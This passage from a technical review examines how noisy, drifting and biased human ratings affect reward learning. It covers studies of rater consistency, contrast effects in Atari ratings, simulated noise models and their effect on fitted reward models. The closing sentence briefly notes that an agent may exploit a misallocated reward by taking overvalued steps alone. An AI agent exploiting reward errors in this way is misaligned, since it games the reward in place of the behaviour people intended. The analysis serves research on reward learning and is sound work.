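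This does not prove that the two kinds of rating are equally informative. The comparison used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, and good-or-bad answers have a lower maximum on it. A rater who correctly called the better half of the clips good and the rest bad would reach only about 0.87 against a target with many distinct values, while a perfect numerical rater could get close to 1. The workers who gave numbers could therefore have scored higher, but apparently didn't. Yu and colleagues got better controllers from the numerical scores than from good-or-bad answers, but only after passing the scores through a filter they call STEADY.

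### The same agent after a weaker or a stronger one

The robot study showed the clips in the same order in both sessions. If an excellent movement lowers the next clip's score by a point, it would have done so both times, and the two scores would still agree. The measured consistency leaves out most of this influence from earlier clips. The workers would probably have agreed with themselves less often if the order had been shuffled between sessions.

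Ramesh and colleagues tested that influence with agents that played the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. They ran six randomised trials with 150 crowdworkers each. Everyone rated two videos, each of a complete game, on a scale from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The researchers wanted to see how people rated a mid-level agent, which scored 40% to 60% of what a top agent could reach. One group first watched a weak agent that scored 10% of the maximum, and another first watched a top agent. A control group saw the mid-level agent straight away.

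The researchers excluded people who failed questions about the game and the task, which left 658 participants across the six trials. The questions came before the videos, so the exclusions should not have favoured any group.

In all three games, people rated the mid-level agent higher after seeing a weak agent and lower after seeing a strong one. The size of the effect can be calculated from the published test statistics. When one person who had just seen a weak agent is paired with one from the control group, the first gave the higher rating in 66% of pairs for Pong, 67% for Beam Rider and 69% for Breakout, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. After a strong agent, people gave the lower rating in 66%, 63% and 64% of pairs, respectively. The effect is clear but moderate, and many people would have given the same rating either way.

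The game score was hidden in these trials. In a further Pong trial, Ramesh and colleagues left it on the screen as an objective measure of how well the agent was doing. People who had seen the weak agent still gave the higher rating 73% of the time, slightly more often than when the score was hidden. The effect of the strong agent fell to 55% and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.0687). These percentages come from separate groups of people, so the changes could partly be chance, but a visible score does not guarantee that people rate by an absolute standard.

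Two more Pong trials used agents from later in training. The contrast effect was about as strong for an agent 60% of the way through training, but was not significant for one at 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the 80% agent looked almost the same as the top agent. That could explain why the top agent no longer made it look worse, but not why the weak agent no longer made it look better, since the gap between the weak agent and the 80% agent had grown. The weak agent may have had no significant effect because people already rated the 80% agent near 5 and had little room to go higher.

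The ratings people gave to the first video also show that the steps of a scale can be uneven. In Breakout, the weak agent averaged 1.16, the mid-level agent 4.06 and the top agent 4.50. An increase from a tenth of the maximum game score to about half raised the average rating by nearly three points, while an increase from half to the full score raised it by less than half a point. Pong showed the opposite pattern, with averages of 1.94, 2.63 and 4.50. A reward model that used these ratings directly would give little extra reward for turning a mid-level Breakout player into an excellent one.

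Each person in these trials rated only two videos, and the agents differed far more than two successive clips from the same agent usually would. The trials establish that contrast effects occur in ratings of agents, but not how large they are over hundreds of ratings, so Ramesh and colleagues had to assume a pattern when they simulated training.

### Repeated scores for language-model answers

In PRISM, a public dataset, people talk to chatbots and score the answers on a scale that goes up to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 pairs of scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. An accurate answer about burying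 a geocache got both 89 and 15 from one person.

These examples do not show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their large gaps. They also report that 19.9% of 683 pairs with near-identical prompts had scores at least 15 points apart. That count includes different answers to the same prompt, which may have deserved different scores. Of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 had identical answers. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but lists 43,933 pairs instead of 683 and puts the inconsistent share at 55%. Neither percentage measures how often people give the same answer different scores.

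Ghafouri and colleagues argue that 25 of the 44 pairs are "non-attitudes", responses from people who had no real opinion. If so, these scores can't be treated as a true reward plus noise. They attribute another 14 to opinions that people formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. They classified the pairs by judgement and acknowledge that others might disagree. A simpler explanation for some of the gaps is that PRISM participants often rated answers from several models side by side, so a plain greeting may have looked good next to one set of answers and poor next to another.

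Their analysis of a second dataset, PluriHarms, comes closer to a usable rate of inconsistency, although people there rated how harmful prompts were, not how good answers were. The researchers chose three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 281 cases where one person had rated both versions from 0 to 100, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The error was systematic for two requests about tampering with a nuclear reactor, which averaged 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other.

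Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent raters are more lenient, because raters whose scores varied more within a topic gave harm ratings about 13 points lower. But the prompts within a topic differ in how harmful they are, so some of that variation is justified. A strict rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to vary. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured consistency.

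*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) also tested repeat ratings, but on ordinary texts instead of model answers. Two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and each annotator's first and second scores correlated at only 0.579 and 0.419, respectively. The texts included some on which annotators had originally differed by more than 50 points, so the correlations may be lower than they would be for typical texts. In the second round, the two annotators agreed with each other better (0.678) than either did with their own earlier scores. Their standards had apparently moved closer together, so good agreement between raters does not show that their standards have stayed the same.

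Comparisons are not perfectly repeatable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), when ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unreliable that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

### Experts who rate model answers

Clinicians have rated language-model answers in several recent studies, but the available figures measure how well they agree with one another, not whether they repeat their own scores. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians had an intraclass correlation of 0.109 for single ratings, which means that only about 11% of the variation in their scores came from real differences between the answers. Averaging the five clinicians' scores raised the correlation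 to 0.379. The clinicians considered most answers medically correct, which lowers the correlation because there were few real differences to detect.

Agreement was much better in *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, where four experts scored treatment recommendations for 151 patients. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.633, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that expertise alone does not determine how reliable a score is.

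Nobody in the robot or Atari studies measured how consistently experts rate. An engineer might pay closer attention than a crowdworker, but pressing a button takes so little specialist knowledge that expertise may not help much. Expertise could matter more in a task where only an expert can see what went wrong, but such a task may also give the expert more qualities to weigh, and so more ways to give a different rating the second time.

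Testing how consistent raters are would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, enough that every rater scores at least 15 to 20 items twice, with at least 20 other items between repeats. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, they estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Experts charge more per rating, but repeating 5% of their ratings would still add only 5% to the budget.

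## How noise is injected to imitate a human rater

Results with simulated raters depend on what kind of error the experimenter adds to the correct rating, and researchers have used quite different kinds.

### From a return to a noisy rating

In their 2025 experiments with several types of feedback, Metz and colleagues drew 10,000 segments for each task from agents saved at different points in training, so that the set contained both clumsy and skilled behaviour. They binned each segment's return into a rating from 1 to 10, added noise to the rating, and fitted the reward model to the result. For example, the noise might turn a 7 into a 5.6, and the reward model would then train on 5.6 as if a person had given it.

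The binning step can change ratings even without noise, because the width of the bins depends on the best and worst segments. When returns run from 0 to 50, a return of 31 earns a 7, but a single segment with a return of 100 would double the width of the bins and turn that 7 into a 4. Metz and colleagues set the bins with a calibration set, and their software can also update the bins while an agent is learning. The same segment can then lose points as the agent improves, much as Knox and Stone expected from human trainers.

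The noise comes from a truncated Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off at fixed limits. Metz and colleagues describe it in two ways that don't agree. The formula in their main text adds to the rating a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and cut off at 1 and 10. Read literally, the formula never adds less than 1. With a spread of 5, it would raise every rating by about 4 points on average and usually push a 7 above the top of the scale.

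According to their appendix, the curve is centred on the original rating and cut off at the ends of the rating scale. This version makes sense, because every noisy rating stays between 1 and 10:

$$\tilde v\sim\mathcal N_T(v,\ \sigma=10\beta,\ 1,\ 10)$$

Here *v* is the correct rating, *ṽ* is the noisy one, *σ* is the spread of the bell curve before truncation, and *β* is the noise level. Metz and colleagues tested noise levels from 0.1 to 3. (Their appendix multiplies *β* by the range of the values, which would be 9 for a scale from 1 to 10, but the difference is small.)

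This noise is meant to imitate a person who confuses neighbouring ratings. It does so at a noise level of 0.1, where a rating of 7 stays between 5.5 and 8.5 about 87% of the time. At 0.5 it stays in that range only 39% of the time, so most of the errors are too large to be confusions between neighbours.

### How truncation compresses the scale

A clip that deserves a 10 can't get a higher rating, so any error lowers it. A clip that deserves a 1 can only move up. The average noisy rating is therefore closer to the middle of the scale than the correct one:

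$$E[\tilde v]=v+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)}{\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{1-v}{\sigma},\quad b=\frac{10-v}{\sigma}$$

*φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For a true rating of 10 and a spread of 5, *a* is −1.8 and *b* is 0. The fraction is −0.69, so the average rating is 10 − 3.45, or 6.55. By symmetry, a true rating of 1 averages 4.45, so a true difference of nine points shrinks to about two in the average ratings.

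The table gives the same calculation for other noise levels, before any rounding of the noisy ratings. The last column is the standard deviation after truncation.

| Noise level *β* | Spread *σ* | Average for a true 1 | Average for a true 7 | Average for a true 10 | Actual standard deviation for a true 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.80 | 7.00 | 9.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.99 | 6.51 | 8.01 | 2.0 |
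| 0.5 | 5 | 4.45 | 5.86 | 6.55 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 4.99 | 5.67 | 6.01 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 5.47 | 5.51 | 5.53 | 2.6 |

At the lowest noise level, the compression affects only the ends of the scale. The step from 9 to 10 shrinks to about half a point, while the step from 7 to 8 hardly changes. At a noise level of 3, the rating carries almost no information about the clip.

Truncated noise therefore contains systematic error as well as random error. If a thousand simulated raters scored the same excellent clip at a noise level of 0.5, their average would still be close to 6.55. The average ratings still rank the clips correctly.

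The last column also shows that *σ* overstates how much the ratings scatter. Doubling *σ* from 2.5 to 5 raises the actual standard deviation only from 2.0 to 2.4. The actual standard deviation can never exceed 2.6, its value when every rating between 1 and 10 is equally likely.

An experimenter could instead clip the ratings, setting anything above 10 to 10 and anything below 1 to 1. With clipping and a spread of 5, half the ratings of a perfect clip would be exactly 10, and the average would be about 8.1. From what they call a brief analysis, Metz and colleagues estimate that truncated noise needs about four times the spread of clipped noise to disturb the ratings as much.

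That factor can't hold at every noise level. With a spread of 1, the bell curve around a 7 hardly reaches either end of the scale, so the two methods give almost the same ratings. Comparing two studies' noise levels can mislead if one study truncates and the other clips.

### Rounding, scatter and harshness in translation ratings

An earlier study modelled several kinds of human error separately and took the size of one from human data. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained translation systems on simulated ratings. As the correct rating, standing in for the average an expert would give, they used sentence-level BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a translation matches the wording of a human reference. The systems received only a perturbed version of this score during this training,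 and the researchers used the original to check their progress.

They used rounding to imitate people who rate on a scale with few levels:

$$\tilde s=\frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

The correct score is *s*, and the number of levels is *g* + 1. With *g* = 5, the possible ratings are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a translation with a correct score of 0.37 is rated 0.4. With *g* = 1, the only ratings are 0 and 1, like thumbs down and thumbs up, and the same translation is rated 0.

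Rounding changes a given score the same way every time, so collecting more ratings of the same translation doesn't reduce the error. Most BLEU scores are much closer to 0 than to 1, which left many of the upper levels empty. A six-level scale may effectively have only three or four levels if the system rarely produces translations good enough for the top ones.

For random error, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that crowdworkers had rated for a machine-translation competition. Several people had rated each translation by comparing it with a reference sentence. The researchers took the average rating as the truth and measured how far individual ratings scattered around it. They then approximated the scatter with two straight lines, on a scale from 0 to 100:

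$$\sigma(s)=\begin{cases}0.64\,s-0.02 & s<50\\ 67-0.67\,s & s\ge 50\end{cases}$$

The spread is 33.5 points for a translation with an average score of 50, 13.4 points at 80, and zero at 100. The simulated rating comes from a bell curve centred on the correct score:

$$\tilde s\sim\mathcal N\big(s,\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2\big)$$

The noise level *λ* multiplies the variance, which is the square of the spread, so setting *λ* to 4 only doubles the spread. At *λ* = 0.2, the spread for a translation that scores 50 is still 15 points.

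People agreed most about very good and very bad translations, partly because a translation can average 98 out of 100 only if nearly everyone scores it close to 100. In the middle of the scale, the fitted spread is 33.5 points, which is larger than the 29 points expected if people picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random. Some raters may have scored these translations very high and others very low, or the two straight lines fitted to the spread may overestimate it where they meet.

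Truncated noise can't reproduce that much scatter. A spread of 33.5 points on a 100-point scale corresponds to about 3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the truncated Gaussian's spread can't exceed 2.6. The translation formula allows enough scatter but doesn't keep the ratings on the scale. For a translation that scores 50, about 14% of the simulated ratings would fall below 0 or above 100.

Nguyen and colleagues introduce this formula under the heading "Experts Have High Variance", but the ratings came from non-experts. The ratings of each translation also came from different people, so the difference between a harsh worker and a generous one adds to the spread. The simulation redraws that difference at random for every translation, so some of the systematic differences in the data become random noise that averages out.

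A second difficulty is that the workers did not rate on the BLEU scale. The German-to-English system started with an average sentence score of about 38, for which the formula gives a spread of about 24 points. But a BLEU score of 38 and a crowdworker's 38 out of 100 may not describe translations of the same quality, so the fit may give the widest spread to the wrong translations. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the sentence itself. In their simulation, two translations with the same score always get the same spread, even if one is much harder to judge.

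They modelled harsh and generous raters with a power function:

$$\tilde s=s^{\rho}$$

A power above 1 imitates a harsh rater. At *ρ* = 4, a score of 0.3 falls to about 0.008, and a score of 0.9 falls to 0.66. (The paper gives the first result as "less than 0.08", which is true but about ten times the actual value.) A power below 1 imitates a generous rater, so at *ρ* = 0.25 a score of 0.3 rises to 0.74.

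The harsh rater still ranks every translation correctly but gives the poor ones almost the same score. Scores of 0.2 and 0.3 end up less than 0.01 apart. A system that starts out producing mostly poor translations would get very little guidance from these ratings.

Nguyen and colleagues note that real non-experts tend to be either harsh or generous, but they used one power at a time. Mixing the two groups could give a worse translation a higher rating than a better one, which neither group does alone. A generous rater with *ρ* = 0.25 gives the poor translation 0.74, while a harsh rater with *ρ* = 4 gives the excellent one 0.66.

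### Occasional ratings at random

People sometimes stop paying attention or press the wrong key, which can cause larger errors than a bell curve with a modest spread usually produces. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, replaced a fraction of the ratings with random ones. Their agent had to collect three coins on an 8-by-8 grid, reach a goal and avoid a dangerous square. It received one rating after each episode, on a scale with either four or six levels.

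Even before the researchers added noise, these ratings were partly random. The program computes a score *z* for each rating level from features of the episode, such as which coins the agent picked up and how far from the goal it finished. It then draws the rating with these probabilities:

$$P(y=i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}e^{z_j}}$$

If the four levels have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rating is 3 about 64% of the time, 2 about 24%, 1 about 9% and 0 about 3%. Elahi and colleagues define the true reward as the average of these ratings, about 2.5 here, so by definition the variation around it is purely random error.

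The added noise mixes in ratings for which every level is equally likely:

$$\tilde P(y=i)=(1-\epsilon)\,P(y=i)+\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

At a noise level *ε* of 0.1, the probability of the top rating falls from 64% to about 60%, and the probability of the lowest rises from 3% to 5%. Random ratings also pull averages towards the middle of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, a clip that would otherwise always get a 10 averages 9.55, and one that would always get a 1 averages 1.45. The difference between any two clips' average ratings shrinks by 10%.

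Random ratings could explain some of the large disagreements that Yu and colleagues found when they showed robot clips twice. Two random scores from 0 to 10 differ by at least three points about 60% of the time, and the figure is similar if only one score is random. Disagreements that large made up 22% of cases, so roughly one rating in five would have to be random to explain them all. A mixture of bell-curve errors and a smaller share of random ratings seems more plausible, but none of these studies simulates one.

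### How the same noise flips comparisons

A simulated rater can also make mistakes in comparisons. The simplest method gives every comparison the same chance of being wrong, and the best-known example is the 10% error rate in Christiano and colleagues' work. Later papers describe this rate in two ways. Metz and colleagues write that 10% of the labels are switched, while Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, write that the person answers at random 10% of the time. A random choice between two options is right half the time, so only 5% of the answers would be wrong. The original paper supports the second description and uses the 10% in the formula that fits the reward model to people's choices.

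With a fixed error rate, a simulated rater is as likely to err on an obvious choice as on a close one. To make errors more likely on close choices, an experimenter can add noise to each option's reward and have the simulated rater choose the option with the higher noisy reward. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) uses this method to simulate people who compare two settings of an assistive robot.

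Suppose option A is better than option B by a gap Δ. The simulated person perceives each reward with its own independent error, drawn from a bell curve with spread *σ*:

$$\tilde r_A=r_A+\varepsilon_A,\qquad \tilde r_B=r_B+\varepsilon_B$$

The perceived gap is then

$$\tilde r_A-\tilde r_B=\Delta+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B)$$

Variances of independent errors add up even when one error is subtracted from the other. The perceived gap therefore has a variance of 2*σ*² and a spread of √2 *σ*. The person picks the worse option whenever the perceived gap is negative, which happens with probability

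$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

With a gap of 1 and a spread of 1, the probability is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. It falls to 7.9% for a gap of 2 and 0.23% for a gap of 4. When the gap is zero, it is 50%. The formula is Thurstone's model with equal spreads and no correlation between the two impressions.

Park and Collins scaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and set the spread to 0.02, so the simulated rater practically never misjudges a gap of 0.16. They wanted it to make errors only on difficult comparisons. They chose this value rather than measuring it from people, and they have not yet tested their method on real users. A person would also get some easy comparisons wrong by pressing the wrong button, and adding a small fixed error rate to the formula would account for that.

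The simulation also includes errors unrelated to the rater's judgement. The robot doesn't carry out its instructions exactly, and the sensors that measure the effect on the person are slightly off. Even if someone accurately reported what they felt, the program would still attach their answer to the wrong measurements.

Metz and colleagues add noise to the returns and derive each comparison from the noisy values. They set the spread of the noise to *β* times the range of returns. If returns run from 0 to 50 and *β* is 0.1, the spread is 5. Ignoring truncation, two clips with returns of 31 and 34 would be ranked in the wrong order 34% of the time, and two with returns of 15 and 35 only 0.2% of the time. At *β* = 0.5, these figures rise to 47% and 29%.

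### What these raters leave out

All of these programs draw each error independently of earlier judgements, so they can't produce drift, although most of the people in Yu and colleagues' study drifted between sessions. They also can't produce contrast effects, which Ramesh and colleagues had to build into their simulation separately.

An experimenter could add these effects to the bell-curve noise. For the *n*th rating by rater *i*, a simple version would be

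$$\tilde v_n=v_n+h_i+d_i\,n+k\,(v_n-v_{n-1})+\varepsilon_n$$

Here *h* is the rater's usual generosity or harshness, *d* is the drift per rating, and *k* is the strength of the contrast effect. Suppose a rater starts half a point too harsh and grows 0.005 points harsher with each rating, and *k* is 0.2. If the hundredth clip deserves a 6 and follows one that deserved a 9, its expected rating is 6 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 4.4, before random error.

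The values are hard to choose. Even the sign of *k* is uncertain, since gymnastics judges sometimes moved their scores towards the previous gymnast's, which a negative *k* would reproduce.

Some simulations give each rater their own preferences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 people who called clips of walking robots good or bad. Each person gave different weights to three qualities, which for one type of robot were stable posture, a consistent direction and the right speed. A person called a clip good if the weighted average of the three was above 0.5.

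A clip might score 0.9 for posture, 0.5 for direction and 0.2 for speed. Someone who gives these qualities weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a total of 0.71 and calls the clip good. Someone who reverses the weights gets 0.36 and calls it bad. Both people have reported their preferences correctly, but if a program pooled their answers, the disagreement would look like noise.

Kim and colleagues then added errors adapted from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for learning from comparisons. Its simulated people can be inconsistent when two clips are close in quality, give more weight to the end of a clip than the beginning, or give the wrong answer. They can also skip a question when neither clip is good, or declare a tie. Kim and colleagues drew one of these five error types at random for each label, and the errors changed 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another.

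Real people probably make some of these errors out of habit. Someone who pays most attention to how a clip ends is likely to do so in every clip. Kim and colleagues' simulation gives each rater lasting preferences but draws a new error type for each label, so the same rater can overweight the ending of one clip and judge the next in full.

A rater's misunderstanding of the task is harder to imitate with any of these formulas. A rater who believes the robot arm should avoid the button would give low scores to the best clips and high scores to the worst. Small errors around the correct rating can't reproduce that pattern, and more ratings from the same person would only repeat the mistake. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise leaves out misunderstandings and misclicks in comparisons, and may therefore underestimate human error.

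### Why shared noise cannot show which judgement is harder

Metz and colleagues gave ratings and comparisons noise of a similar size to see how well each kind of feedback works when the underlying judgement is equally poor. This is a reasonable test of how much information each format preserves and how well a learning algorithm uses it. It can't show whether people find ratings harder to give than comparisons, because the experimenters assumed that people perceive the clips equally well in both tasks.

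In Thurstone's model, where errors in perception are independent, a person misorders two clips equally often whether they compare the clips or rate them separately. The same is true by design in Metz and colleagues' simulation, apart from the effects of binning and truncation.

Real people could make different errors when comparing clips than when rating them, in ways the simulation leaves out. A comparison cancels errors that affect both clips alike, but separate ratings become less reliable if people's idea of a 7 shifts from one rating to the next. If two clips deserve a 7 and a 5, and people perceive each with a spread of 1.4 points, their ratings put the clips in the right order 84% of the time. Adding a shift with a spread of 1 point to each rating would lower that to 79%. But comparing two long videos might be harder than rating them if the person has half forgotten the first by the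 end of the second. An experimenter could make either format look better by choosing the sizes of these errors.

The benchmark also gives comparisons some advantage over ratings, because Metz and colleagues leave out pairs whose returns differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of all returns. The simulated person therefore skips the closest comparisons but still rates hard and easy clips alike. To match the simulation to human error, researchers would have to ask the same people to rate and compare the same clips, measure the noise in each task, and add that amount to its simulated version.

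Metz and colleagues describe their Gaussian noise as a simple assumption and call for studies of real people to set the noise for each type of feedback. Yu and colleagues' repeated clips allow a first estimate for ratings. They imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 to 1.45 points, which corresponds to a noise level of roughly 0.11 to 0.15, near the bottom of the range that Metz and colleagues tested. This estimate covers only how much one person's ratings vary on an easy task, so simulating several people or a task that is harder to judge would need more noise and probably a separate level of harshness for each rater.

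## What noisy ratings do to the reward model

A reward model learns from many ratings, so its predictions can be more accurate than any single rating. How much of the error cancels depends on the kind of error and on how flexible the model is.

### A linear reward fitted by least squares

Suppose the reward of a robot clip depends on one feature *x*, such as how close the gripper got to the button. Standardise the feature so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the clips. Each rating is then

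$$v_i=a+\theta x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here *a* is the average rating, *θ* is the number of points a clip gains per standard deviation of closeness, and *ε* is random error with spread *σ*. Least squares picks the line that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Its slope is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_i v_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}=\theta+\frac{\sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i x_i^2},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

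If the errors average to zero, so does the last term of the slope, and the estimate is correct on average. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true slope. With 100 ratings whose errors have a spread of 2, the standard error is 0.2, so a true slope of 1 gives an estimate between 0.6 and 1.4 about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 ratings.

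Fitting more features takes more ratings. The typical error of the model's predictions for the rated clips is *σ* times the square root of *p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of coefficients and *n* is the number of ratings. With ten coefficients and 100 ratings, that is 0.63 points. The effects of correlated features are also harder to separate. If closeness and speed correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each slope rises from 0.2 to 0.46.

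Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a stronger result for good-or-bad feedback. Their algorithm also fits people's answers by least squares. It chooses all its questions before receiving any answers, each time picking the action on which two models could differ most while nearly agreeing on the actions already chosen. The number of questions it needs does not grow when the policy has to be more accurate. It avoids the square-root rule because it only has to learn whether a person would call an action good more than half the time, not the exact proportion. For example, if each answer is right 80% of the time, the majority of eleven independent answers is wrong only about 1% of the time.

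The proof assumes that answers are independent and that people do better than chance by some minimum margin. It also defines the correct reward as the answer the person gives most often, so a consistent misjudgment counts as correct and the guarantee covers only random error.

### Two raters who reverse the order

Suppose four segments deserve a 3, a 4, a 6 and a 7. A generous rater, who adds two points to every score, rates the two poor segments, and a harsh rater, who subtracts two points, rates the two good ones. The last column shows what a linear model learns if its feature tracks the true reward.

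| Segment | True reward | Rater | Rating | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Generous | 5 | 5.4 |
| B | 4 | Generous | 6 | 5.2 |
| C | 6 | Harsh | 4 | 4.8 |
| D | 7 | Harsh | 5 | 4.6 |

Each rater puts their own two segments in the right order, but the fitted line has a slope of −0.2 instead of 1, so the model ranks the worst segment first and the best one last. A million ratings collected in the same way would give the same slope with a smaller standard error. A more flexible model that reproduced the four ratings exactly would also rank the segments incorrectly, with B first and C last.

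If each rater's bias has size *b*, the slope in this example is 1 − 0.6*b*. A bias of one point leaves a slope of 0.4, so the order is right but the differences are too small. The order reverses once the bias exceeds about 1.7 points. Which rater scores which segments matters as much as the size of the bias. If the generous rater had scored A and D and the harsh one B and C, the slope would have been 1.

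A project could end up with the bad assignment by accident if one person rates the clumsy behaviour from early in training and a stricter colleague takes over once the agent has improved. Knox and Stone expected a rater to become stricter as the agent improves, which would produce the same pattern with only one rater.

### Uneven scales

Occasional random ratings do little harm, because they shrink all differences between average ratings by the same proportion, and a model that learns those averages still ranks everything correctly. Distortions that change some differences more than others are worse, because reinforcement learning adds rewards up.

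In Ramesh and colleagues' Breakout trial, the weak, mid-level and top agents earned roughly 10%, 50% and 100% of the top game score, and their average ratings were 1.16, 4.06 and 4.50. An agent that played like the top agent half the time and like the weak one otherwise would earn about 55% of the top score on average, slightly more than the mid-level agent. But its average rating would be 2.83, far below the mid-level agent's 4.06. The ratings put the three original agents in the right order, but choosing by average rating would mean picking the mid-level agent over the mixed one, which has the higher average score.

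People can also avoid the middle of a scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains language models to ask good research questions, annotators scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. After a quarter of the annotations, over 85% of the scores were 1s or 5s. With that distribution, each score carries at most about 1.7 bits of information, compared with 2.3 if annotators used all five scores equally often. The questions may have been mostly very good or very bad. If they weren't, a model fitted to the scores would exaggerate differences near the middle of the scale and miss those near the ends.

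### Behaviour that is harder to rate

Unequal noise doesn't bias the fitted slope, but it makes the estimate less precise than it could be, because squared-error loss counts every rating equally even when some are much more reliable than others. Suppose 50 clips are easy to judge, with a spread of 1 point in their ratings, and another 50 are hard, with a spread of 3. If a line is fitted to the easy clips alone, its slope has a standard error of 0.14. Adding the hard clips makes the estimate worse, raising the standard error to 0.22. Weighting each of the 100 ratings by the inverse of its variance would lower it to 0.13.

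The amount of noise seems to differ from item to item. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models predicted how much people's ratings of a text would vary. Depending on the method, predicted and actual variance correlated at 0.34 to 0.39 for offensiveness and 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech. So some of the disagreement is predictable, though most is not.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that scores from reward models and other language models correlate much less with human ratings on answers that annotators disagree about. This may be because reward models learn less from noisier ratings. But the average rating is also less reliable when annotators disagree, so even a perfect model's scores would correlate less with it.

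Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that ratings of the same answer can form several clusters, rather than scatter around one correct score, because people hold different values or interpret the criteria differently. If half the raters give an answer a 2 and the other half a 9, a model that minimises squared error predicts 5.5, as it would for an answer that everybody found mediocre. That prediction is right if the aim is to maximise the average rating, but it hides that half the raters strongly disliked the answer. Wang and colleagues' model instead predicts a whole distribution of rewards, while *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes a model that predicts the variance as well as the average.

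### How a neural network memorises errors

Fitting a straight line to noisy ratings cancels out most of the errors, but a neural network can be flexible enough to fit each one. Metz and colleagues trained networks with six layers of 256 units, or roughly 300,000 adjustable weights, on 10,000 ratings. If two nearly identical clips both deserve a 6 but get a 4 and an 8, such a network can predict 4 for one and 8 for the other. Its training error on those two clips is then zero, although both predictions are two points off.

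Networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise wrong labels. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), networks at first predicted the correct category even for many mislabelled examples, and later memorised the wrong labels. The paper proves that both phases occur even in simple linear models if the data have many dimensions. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that networks can eventually memorise every noisy label.

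Each training step adds up the corrections from individual examples. Corrections that reflect a shared pattern reinforce one another, while those from random rating errors mostly cancel, so the network learns the pattern first. After that, most of the remaining difference between its predictions and the ratings is rating error, and further training fits the network to it.

The quality of a reward model depends partly on when training stops. Metz and colleagues trained for at most 100 passes through the data, stopping early after five passes without improvement. They also penalised large weights and averaged the predictions of four overlapping sub-networks. These precautions limit how much the model memorises random errors, but they don't remove systematic ones. If a rater is consistently harsh towards a certain kind of behaviour, the network learns that pattern too.

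Held-out ratings can show when memorisation begins, but they contain noise too. At a noise level of 0.5, ratings of a segment that deserves a 7 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Even a model that predicted their mean exactly would have an average squared error of nearly 6. A high loss on held-out ratings can therefore come from noise in the ratings even when the model is good, so simulation studies also compare the learned reward with the true one.

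### One rating for fifty steps

Each rating covers a whole segment of up to fifty steps, so the reward model has to learn how much each step contributed from the ratings of segments with different mixes of steps. The number of ratings this takes depends on how much the mixes vary.

Suppose a step near the button is worth 0.2 and any other step is worth nothing. If the number of near steps has a standard deviation of 5 across segments, 100 ratings whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 give an estimate of a near step's value with a standard error of 0.04. If the segments are more alike and the number of near steps has a standard deviation of only 1, the standard error rises to 0.2, as large as the value itself. Reducing it to 0.04 again would take 2,500 ratings. If two kinds of step always occur together in the same proportion, no number of ratings can separate their values.

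If the reward model divides a segment's rating wrongly among its steps, the errors cancel in the sum, so they do little harm while the agent behaves much as it did in the rated segments. They become harmful if the agent finds a way to take the overvalued steps without the others.

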